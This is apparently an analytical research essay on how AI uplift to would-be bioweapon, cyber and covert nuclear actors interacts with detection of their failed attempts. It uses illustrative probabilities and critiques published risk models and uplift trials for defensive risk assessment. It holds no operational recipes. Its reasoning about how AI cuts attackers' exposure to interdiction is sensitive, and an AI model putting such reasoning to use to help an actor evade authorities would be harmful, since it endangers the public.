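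With 20 attempts, detection prevents 219 successes per 1,000 unaided campaigns and 159 per 1,000 campaigns with AI. If nobody intervened, an unaided actor would succeed within 20 attempts 88% of the time, but often only after many failures, any of which could have led to interdiction. AI makes success come earlier, so there are fewer chances for interdiction to prevent it.

In this example, the exposure part becomes positive at 12 attempts and exceeds half of the total gain at 24. At the earlier illustrative rate of six attempts a year, those points come after two and four years of work.

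Detection is useful even when the exposure part is negative. With five attempts, it lowers the chance of success with AI from 67% to 62%.

### Other ways to divide the same gain

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when one event can prevent another. A drug may seem to protect men from dying of prostate cancer partly because it makes some of them die earlier of something else. *Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (Valtanen, Härkänen and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in a trial of oestrogen treatment, comparing 125 men on the highest dose with 127 on a placebo. The estimates suggest that the increase in other deaths explains very little of the apparent benefit, though the margins of error are wide.

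They start from the controlled direct effect, an established measure of the effect a treatment would have if the competing event never happened. With AI as the treatment, success as the outcome and interdiction as the competing event, this is the technical part defined above. They divide the rest of the treatment's effect into three parts. Two of these are zero if the treatment doesn't change the risk of the competing event, which leaves the part they call reference interception. In one of their simulations, the treatment has no effect on the competing event, but reference interception still reduces the treatment's benefit at first and increases it later. The exposure part changes sign in the same way.

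Valtanen and colleagues also describe a division into natural effects, in which the indirect part includes only the treatment's effect through the risk of the competing event. In the example above, AI changes the number of failures, but each failure carries a 5% risk with or without AI, so the exposure part is zero for every attempt budget under this definition. It would differ from zero only if AI changed *d* or added a risk of its own, for example because an AI company might refer the actor to the police.

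A simpler method is to count how many fewer campaigns the authorities stop. With AI, some campaigns succeed that the authorities would otherwise have stopped, and others succeed that would otherwise have been abandoned. The first group can be called the exposure part. The table compares the three definitions in percentage points.

| Attempts | Total gain from AI | Exposure part, by removing detection | Exposure part, by counting interdictions | Exposure part, by natural effects |
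|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 24.7 | −1.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 12.9 | 0 |
| No limit | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 0 |

With 20 attempts, lower exposure could therefore account for none of the gain, about a third of it, or about three quarters. Counting interdictions gives a higher figure than removing detection does, because the count includes campaigns that would have run out of attempts even if the authorities had not stopped them.

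The definitions measure different things. An agency can count interdictions to estimate how many fewer campaigns it will stop. An analyst can remove detection to estimate how much of AI's effect depends on failures being risky, which is closer to what a risk estimate needs. Natural effects show whether AI makes each failure safer for the actor. Saying that a third of AI's uplift comes from lower exposure means little without specifying the definition used.

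Statisticians have not settled on one approach. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) describes three frameworks for dividing an effect when there are competing events. In certain settings all three lead to the same calculation, although they rest on different assumptions. *Direct and Indirect Treatment Effects in the Presence of Semi-Competing Risks* (2023) notes the criticism that dividing an effect into two parts ignores the interaction between them. It checks its results by swapping the treatment and control groups and dividing the effect again.

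When there are two sources of exposure, the order in which the analyst removes them also matters. Suppose an actor with no limit on attempts makes six a year, with a *d* of 5% and a background hazard of 0.3 a year. Doubling *p* from 10% to 20% raises his chance of success from 51% to 69%, a gain of 17.7 points. Setting *d* to zero reduces the gain to 13.3 points, so the risk from failures seems to account for 4.4 points. If the analyst removes the background hazard first, the gain is 14.4 points, and setting *d* to zero then reduces it to zero, so the same risk accounts for 14.4 points. It is safer to remove both risks together and report one exposure part, which here is the full 17.7 points.

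### When each part dominates

Lower exposure matters most for an actor who could keep trying until he succeeded if he weren't caught, while a better chance of technical success matters most when money, materials or skill allow only a few realistic attempts.

Skill belongs on this list because whether 20 attempts are few or many depends on *p*. Suppose AI raises *p* from 1% to 2%, with *d* still at 5%. An actor with 20 attempts gains 10.2 points with detection and 15.0 without it, so the exposure part is clearly negative. It stays negative until the actor can make nearly 200 attempts, far more than any covert laboratory is likely to manage. Even a well-funded actor who lacks skill gains from AI mainly because each attempt is more likely to work.

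A higher *d* makes the exposure part larger, whether it is positive or negative. If *p* rises from 10% to 20% and *d* is 20%, the exposure part is −5.5 points with five attempts and 8.9 points with 20 attempts. If *d* is 1%, the figures are −0.3 and 1.6 points.

AI might have helped Aum Shinrikyo mainly by letting it succeed sooner or with fewer attempts, rather than by lowering its exposure. The group had years to work and money to spend, which might have made lower exposure the larger effect, but the police repeatedly failed to follow up what they knew. If the group's *d* was as low as that suggests, preventing failures would have done little to keep it free.

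AI might also save an actor enough time or materials to make more attempts, without making each attempt more likely to succeed. At a *p* of 10%, going from five attempts to ten raises the chance of success by 17.1 points with detection and 24.2 without it, so the exposure part is −7.1 points. The chance of interdiction rises from 14% to 23%. This kind of help makes the actor more dangerous and more likely to be caught, so an analyst shouldn't assume that all AI assistance that raises the chance of success also lowers exposure.

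### Applying a measured ratio

In Active Site's laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These ratios may not carry over to the formula, but the table shows what would happen if they applied to a *p* of 10%, with *d* at 5%.

| Multiple of *p* | *p* | Campaign success, no limit | Campaign success, five attempts |
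|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 7.4% | 62% | 29% |
| 1 (no AI) | 10% | 69% | 37% |
| 1.42 | 14.2% | 77% | 49% |
| 2.62 | 26.2% | 88% | 73% |

In the central estimate, AI raises success by about eight points for the actor with no limit on attempts, all through lower exposure. For the actor with five attempts, it raises success by about 12 points, and the contribution from exposure is slightly negative. In both cases, the interval includes a loss.

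These figures are only an illustration, because the trial did not measure *p*. The ratio of 1.42 describes success within eight weeks of unlimited attempts, not success per attempt.

In the earlier example with limits of five and eight attempts, either raising *p* from 10% to 16% or making more attempts at the same *p* produced a rise of about that size. An actor with no limit on attempts would have a 79% chance of success at the higher *p*, but still 69% at the original *p*.

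Forecasters seem to expect a laboratory result to carry over only partly to real events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Detection is only one possible reason for the smaller figure, since an outbreak also requires someone who intends to cause it and steps that the trial left out.

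### What uplift studies would have to record

A small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows why counting attempts is useful. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a protein, a harmless three-day task. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Each person could try twice.

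| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed the task within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Total attempts | 9 | 7 |
| Failed attempts | 6 | 3 |

AI appears to triple success if the study ends after one attempt, but to raise it by only a third if people get a second attempt. The gap narrows when the unaided group can try again, as it did in the calculations without detection. The number of failures per success falls from 2 to 0.75, and this measure is much more useful for analyzing exposure.

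Ten people are far too few to estimate the size of any effect. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so second attempts did not depend only on AI or the internet. In each group, a laboratory test did not find the protein in the samples of one person who had completed the task.

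Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments and recording the number and type of mistakes in each, as well as whether people finish. A study measuring exposure would need a few more records, which the table lists beside what the much larger Active Site trial published.

| Record for each stage | What it would help to estimate | What Hong and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
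| Attempts, including those by people who never succeed | *p* and the attempt budget | Median attempts among people who succeeded |
| Failures and their causes | How often the actor runs the risk *d* | The furthest step each participant reached |
| Orders, including repeats and corrections | Exposure through suppliers | Time to the first request and the first correct request, for cloning |
| Accidents and injuries | How many failures might leave a trace | No counts |
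| Working hours and calendar time | The attempt rate, *r*, and time exposed to the background hazard | Time to success |

#### Deciding what counts as an attempt

Researchers would need to define an attempt before the study begins. In the cloning task, participants could submit up to four samples a day for each of the two products they had to make. Counting four samples from one piece of work as four failures would overstate exposure, because they are not four separate chances to attract attention. Recording only the final submission would miss earlier failures that used up materials. Researchers could avoid both problems by counting physical attempts and submitted samples separately.

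Knowing why people stopped would also help. In the Active Site trial, 12 people in the internet group and 13 in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions, so AI had no obvious effect on whether they stayed. But how long paid volunteers persist is weak evidence of how long someone determined to make a weapon would. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the AI group should be about as large as one divided by the chance that the imagined actor gives up after a failure. For a dedicated actor with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people. A group that large would help researchers notice rare successes, but a study that allowed each person only one or two attempts would still not show how such an actor improves over a long series of failures.

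#### Measuring time

Participants in the Active Site trial worked 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, over eight weeks. Someone working 40 hours a week would reach that total in less than four weeks. The background hazard depends on calendar time, while the number of attempts depends partly on working hours, so an analyst needs both figures.

The trial's times to success are also hard to interpret stage by stage. Participants worked on several tasks at once, the organisers released the tasks on different dates, and participants had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production. A delay at one stage may only mean that someone was busy with another or waiting for permission to begin. A log of the hours spent on each attempt would help distinguish these delays from slow progress on the task itself.

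#### Why the records must be separate for each stage

The same technical improvement can have very different effects at different stages. Consider a two-stage campaign in which *p* is 10% at both stages. The actor can repeat the first stage without limit, and *d* there is 5%, but he has materials for only one try at the second. His overall chance of success is 6.9%.

If AI doubles *p* at the first stage, the overall chance of success rises by 1.4 points, all of it through lower exposure. If AI doubles *p* at the second stage, the chance rises by 6.9 points, almost five times as much. Without detection, the second-stage improvement would add 10 points, so exposure reduces AI's effect here. A study that reported only that AI doubled average success per attempt would not show this difference between stages.

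Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest letting people attempt every stage even if they fail an earlier one, which would provide more data on the later stages. But in a real campaign, only people who passed the early stages would reach the later ones, and they may be more skilled than those who failed. Researchers should therefore also report each stage's results separately for people who passed the earlier ones.

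#### Reporting the results

Current proposals for reporting uplift would not supply most of these figures. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. Reporting these results would make studies easier to compare but would leave out the number of failures.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes closer. Its template for a well-supported claim specifies the population, outcome, comparison and study period for an effect, and it also calls for data on how the effect arises. Researchers could apply this template to failed attempts per participant as well as the usual success rate.

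The extra cost would probably be modest. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and most of the cost of such trials is fixed, according to the METR post on its lessons. Participants kept notebooks and staff recorded the result of each submitted sample, so some counts of failures could probably come from these records without a new trial.

Researchers might have good reasons to withhold some results, since the details could show which stages give people the most trouble. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends disclosing as much about the design of uplift tasks as is feasible and safe. To report exposure, researchers could publish the total number of failures in each group and give the figures for each stage to government analysts in confidence.

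## How published risk estimates treat detection

In the best-known risk estimates, the chance of being caught does not rise with the number of failed attempts, so these models could not use researchers' counts of failures even if they were published. Righetti models lone attackers who try to start an epidemic, Anterola and colleagues model the misuse of AI more generally, and Murray and colleagues model cyberattacks. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model secret nuclear programmes run by states.

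### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti estimates the yearly chance that an individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six parameters, with separate values for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field, and everyone else. It counts only those who could afford the equipment.

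In the AI scenario, a trial finds that AI increases the share of STEM graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months by 10 percentage points. Judges also rate the graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Arrows in the table mark the values that change with AI.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
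| *L*: share who could succeed in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| *O*: operational factor | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| *R*: people per million who try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| *E*: chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| *D*: expected deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

With AI, the number of people able to make such a weapon rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the yearly chance with AI is very wide, from 0.15% to nearly 13%.

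#### What the operational factor means

Righetti's report defines *O* in full as the share of people capable of the laboratory work who would also overcome the obstacles outside it. The arithmetic follows this definition, since 33,000 PhDs who could succeed in a laboratory are multiplied by an *O* of 65% to give 22,000. The report's summary table instead describes *O* as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". Under that description, two thirds of the PhDs would fail but only a third of everyone else would, which seems backwards.

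The AI scenario gives a second check on what *O* means. If *O* is a success rate, multiplying the central values gives a yearly risk of 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it, close to the published results. If *O* were the share stopped, the figure with AI would be about 2.7%. The label in the summary is therefore almost certainly reversed.

These calculations use the *O* of 26% that the report's detailed tables give for the two groups without PhDs. The summary gives 33% instead. The two figures may be the median and mean of the same estimate, because a skewed distribution running from 10% to 70% has roughly that median and mean. The text also mentions 50%, which matches neither figure.

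In this model, about a third of the capable PhDs and around 70% of the other capable people fail for practical reasons, which include being caught. *O* also covers getting supplies, setting up a working laboratory and carrying out the attack, so an analyst can't work out *d* from it.

#### The evidence behind it

Righetti found no direct data on *O* and used comparisons instead. One database records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts. In studies of lone attackers, between 21% and 76% leaked something about their plans. Success rates were lowest for plots against US presidents since the Second World War, where two of 32 injured the target, and highest for sophisticated heists, where 18 of 23 succeeded.

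All these sources count whole plots, so a plotter who fails once before an arrest and one who fails ten times each appear as one failed plot. Some of the plots also failed for technical reasons, which *L* already covers. Righetti acknowledges this problem for terrorist attacks in general and treats their low success rate as a lower bound.

Righetti keeps *O* the same with AI because he expects two effects to cancel out. AI would help people plan, but the people it newly enables would be less able than the few who could have succeeded without it. This is a reasonable judgement, but it leaves out that people who fail less often in the laboratory give the authorities fewer chances to catch them.

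#### Where repeated attempts enter the model

Repeated attempts affect only *L*, through an estimate of how long people persist. Righetti assumes that half of people drop out each time the required effort doubles, so of those willing to spend a month on the work, about 16% would spend six months and 8% would spend a year.

In one of Righetti's made-up examples, ten people are willing to spend a month, but only two of them would spend three. A month allows one attempt with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three attempts with a 50% chance overall, so an average of 1.8 people succeed. If AI makes it possible to fit three attempts into a month, the average rises to five. In this example, failed attempts take time but carry no risk of being caught.

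Arrests still affect the persistence figures indirectly, because some of the evidence comes from 27 past plots, many of which ended because police arrested the plotter. Righetti notes this and says the figures probably understate persistence. An analyst who used them unadjusted would count some arrests twice, once as people giving up and again in *O*.

### Adding failures to Righetti's estimate

An analyst could split *O* into two factors: the chance of getting through the failed attempts without interdiction, and the chance of overcoming every other obstacle. If, for illustration, everyone without AI has a *p* of 10% and a *d* of 5%, with no limit on attempts, the first factor is 69%, as before. To keep *O* at Righetti's values, the second factor must then be 97% for PhDs and 38% for the others.

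If AI raises *p* to 20%, the first factor rises to 83%. *O* then goes from 67% to 81% for PhDs and from 26% to 31% for everyone else. The table shows the yearly risk of an epidemic with AI in this case and two other made-up cases. Without AI, the risk is 0.16% in every row.

| Assumption | Yearly risk with AI |
|---|---|
| *O* does not change, as in Righetti's model | 1.14% |
| *d* is 5%, and AI raises everyone's *p* from 10% to 20% | 1.37% |
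| The same rise in *p*, but *d* is 30% for people without a PhD | 1.80% |
| *d* is 5%, and with AI *p* is 20% for PhDs but only 5% for the others | 0.96% |

In the last row, people without PhDs seem to do worse at the work with AI because the group includes different people. The 1% of STEM graduates who could succeed unaided are unusually able. With AI, the group grows to 11% and includes many weaker people, who may fail more often along the way. A model that counts failures could therefore give a lower risk than Righetti's.

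*O* also limits how large the correction can be. For PhDs with a *p* of 10%, *d* can't be much above 5%, because otherwise more than a third of them would be caught and *O* could not be 67%. Even if AI removed every practical obstacle for everyone, *O* would only reach 100%, and the yearly risk would be about 3.8%, which is more than three times the original figure but well within Righetti's range.

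Accounting for the time an attempt takes gives a correction of similar size. In the forecasts that Righetti used for *L*, about 63% of the unaided successes by STEM graduates come from people who work for at least a year, while the AI scenario concerns success within three months. At the illustrative background hazard of 0.3 a year, an actor has a 74% chance of avoiding interdiction for a year and a 93% chance for three months. *O* should therefore be about a quarter higher for the quicker actor, even if *d* is zero.

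### What reviewers and forecasters estimated

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. According to Righetti, their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. For the experts alone, it was 0.2% and 0.6%. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's figures, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

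The reviewers were least comfortable with *O*. For people without a STEM degree, their range was 5.5% to 40%, compared with Righetti's 10% to 70%. One reviewer could not estimate operational success for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, because the two were "too intertwined". Another warned that someone who is good at the science may be terrible at security. A third raised *O* slightly in the AI scenario but doubted that it was worth estimating. Righetti notes that four others made similar comments.

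Skill and exposure are hard to separate partly because the number of failures depends on skill and also affects exposure. Asking reviewers about people who succeed after two failures and people who succeed after ten would let them say how much each factor matters.

Righetti ran a larger survey with help from the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters gave estimates without seeing Righetti's. The median expert expected half of would-be lone attackers to persist for three months and 8% for a year. Estimates of success in the laboratory differed by several orders of magnitude. The median expert estimated that about 10% of STEM graduates could overcome one of the main practical obstacles, though a large group put the share far higher. Righetti treats the 10% as a lower bound because the question covered all STEM graduates, not just those able to do the laboratory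 work.

Forecasts of intent were the least reliable. Two respondents' answers implied that one person in 1,000 would try to make an epidemic weapon in a given year, which Righetti calls absurd. Such forecasts are also hard to check because the events they predict are so rare. The reviewers' uncertainty grew as the questions moved further from laboratory work. Their range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for epidemic risk, and three for expected deaths.

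### Models that multiply stages or count attempts

The harm equations of Anterola and colleagues have no separate term for detection. An analyst can allow for arrest by lowering the probability of passing a stage, but that probability is the same for someone who passed the previous stage on the first try and someone who needed ten tries.

Anterola and colleagues use the same probabilities for every type of actor and say that they neglect correlation between stages. Their estimates therefore leave out evidence about an actor that carries over from earlier stages. If authorities already have two reports about someone from the first stage, a single failure at the second may be enough for them to act. Each stage's probability already assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, so it could also take earlier failures into account.

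The model also has an "exposure scalar", which differs from exposure as defined here. It adjusts the harm from AI for how a company releases an AI model. Public access through the company's own service counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and an AI model that anyone can download may count as more than 1. The stated reasons for the higher value are that people can copy the AI model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into other tools. The provider also loses any chance to notice what users are doing, which would be another reason to raise the value but is not among those given.

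Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons. They do calculate results for cyberattacks, but they describe the inputs as illustrative.

#### Why more attacks and better attacks are not equivalent

The cyber risk model by Murray and colleagues is the easiest of the four to adapt, because it already counts attempts per actor per year. But the number of attempts is independent of the chance of success, so an attacker who keeps failing makes as many attempts as one who keeps succeeding. Doubling the number of attempts therefore has the same effect on expected successes as doubling the success rate.

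This is no longer true if failures can end a campaign. Suppose a criminal group plans 50 attacks a year and carries on after each success. Each attack has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the group stopped before its next attack. These numbers are made up.

| Case | Attacks actually made | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 planned attacks, *p* = 10% | 40 | 4.0 |
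| 100 planned attacks, *p* = 10% | 66 | 6.6 |
| 50 planned attacks, *p* = 20% | 41 | 8.3 |

Doubling the number of planned attacks raises the number of successful attacks by only about 60%, because the group is more likely to be stopped before it finishes. The number of successful attacks slightly more than doubles if the success rate doubles instead. An analyst who ignores the risk of being stopped would overestimate the harm from AI that only lets criminals attack more often. The error is small if the authorities rarely catch anyone.

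### Allison and Herzog's model of nuclear programmes

Detection has a much larger role in the model by Allison and Herzog. They describe a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others find out. An "attempt" in their model is a state's whole secret programme, which is a campaign in the terms used here.

The model gives each side a score. The score for technologies that help a secret programme starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The score for detection starts at 50 and rises in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. Allison and Herzog chose these numbers to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead today. If *G* is the first score minus the second, the chance that others detect a programme is

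detection probability = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × *G*))

The 0.1 is a floor, because some chance of discovery always remains. (An earlier equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make detection easier as the secret programme's advantage grew. The version above is the one that makes sense.)

States start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection and adding the results over ten years gives the expected number of undetected programmes. The table shows the results for three speeds of AI progress. In the "opportunism" column, states become up to four times as likely to start a programme once technology clearly favours secrecy. The last column instead assumes three large, early improvements in detection.

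| Scenario | Enabling technology doubles every | Undetected programmes in ten years | With opportunism | With better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.39 |

The 0.40 corresponds to a 33% chance of at least one undetected programme in the decade, and the 1.44 corresponds to a 76% chance. Recalculating from the published inputs gives nearly the same results for the first column but about 1.34 for the highest figure.

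#### Testing the 90% calibration

Allison and Herzog say they chose the 0.4 in the equation to match the IAEA's aim of detecting about 90% of significant diversions of nuclear material. But at the starting gap of −30, the equation gives a detection probability of more than 99.999%, so about one programme in 180,000 would escape detection, rather than one in ten. The equation gives 90% only when detection is about five points ahead.

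The 0.4 would have to be about 0.07 to give 90% at today's assumed gap. This change barely affects the ten-year totals, which become 0.18, 0.26 and 0.40. More programmes escape detection in the early years, but fewer do later because detection worsens more gradually as the gap closes.

The correction changes the estimated benefit of better detection much more. In the limited AI scenario, Allison and Herzog find that the three improvements cut the expected number of undetected programmes by 98%. In their version, the improvements also make the curve one and a half times as steep. If the steepness starts at 0.07 and increases by the same ratio, the improvements cut the expected number by about 70%, from 0.18 to 0.05. That is still a large benefit, but the 98% cut depends on detection being almost perfect whenever it is well ahead.

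#### What detection depends on

The model gives each programme a single detection probability, which depends on the gap in the year the programme starts. A programme that fails repeatedly over eight years is therefore no more likely to be discovered than one that succeeds in two. In the model, AI helps a state hide its programme by improving the state's technology, but not by reducing failures or shortening the work.

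In the transformative scenario, the chance of detection soon falls to its floor of 10%. If that 10% applied separately to each of five failures instead of once to the whole programme, the chance of escaping detection would fall from 90% to 59%, and the total would fall from 0.40 to about 0.26. If AI then cut the failures from five to two, the chance of escaping would rise to 81% and the total to 0.36. These numbers are illustrative, and a state can probably hide a failed test inside a large laboratory better than an individual can hide one at home.

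Detection also does not always stop a state. Allison and Herzog list four countries whose programmes have been discovered since 1991, and one of them, North Korea, still built nuclear weapons. Their results therefore measure how many programmes stay secret rather than how many succeed.

The same list partly supports their starting rate of 0.05 a year. Leaving out two programmes that began before 1991 gives a rate of about 0.06 a year. But the list contains only discovered programmes, so the true rate of attempts could be higher.

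### The case for leaving failures out

The modellers have good reasons for keeping detection simple, mainly that there are hardly any data on failed attempts in covert weapons work. A model with separate values for *p*, *d*, the background hazard and the attempt budget would need four guesses for each type of actor, whereas Righetti makes one guess about obstacles outside the laboratory. The extra parameters could make the result look more precise without making it more accurate.

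Simple models are easier for readers to challenge. Righetti left out a formal link between laboratory and operational success to keep the model transparent, and put an interactive version online so that readers could try their own numbers. Allison and Herzog did the same, and present their index as a way to structure the analysis, not as a forecast.

Extra stages can also bias an estimate downwards. Righetti warned reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people multiply many probabilities but ignore that anyone who passes the early stages is probably good at the later ones. An analyst who simply extended Righetti's model with a factor for surviving failures would make this mistake, because *O* already includes some of that risk.

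These arguments are convincing for an estimate of overall risk. The failure-dependent versions of Righetti's estimate run from 0.96% to 1.80% a year, while the published range is 0.15% to nearly 13%. Knowing more about how many people would try to make such a weapon would narrow the estimate far more than knowing more about *d*.

They are less convincing when the question is what AI changes or what a defender should do. If *O* is the same with and without AI, it doesn't affect the factor by which AI multiplies a given group's risk, so the model can't show whether AI makes people harder to catch. It also can't show the value of following up more reports of failed experiments, because it doesn't include the number of failures.

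An analyst could fix part of this without new data. Righetti already estimates how laboratory success depends on the months of work people put in, so the model could use one value of *O* for short campaigns and a lower one for long campaigns. Reviewers would have to give two estimates instead of one, but the situations they were asked about would be easier to picture.
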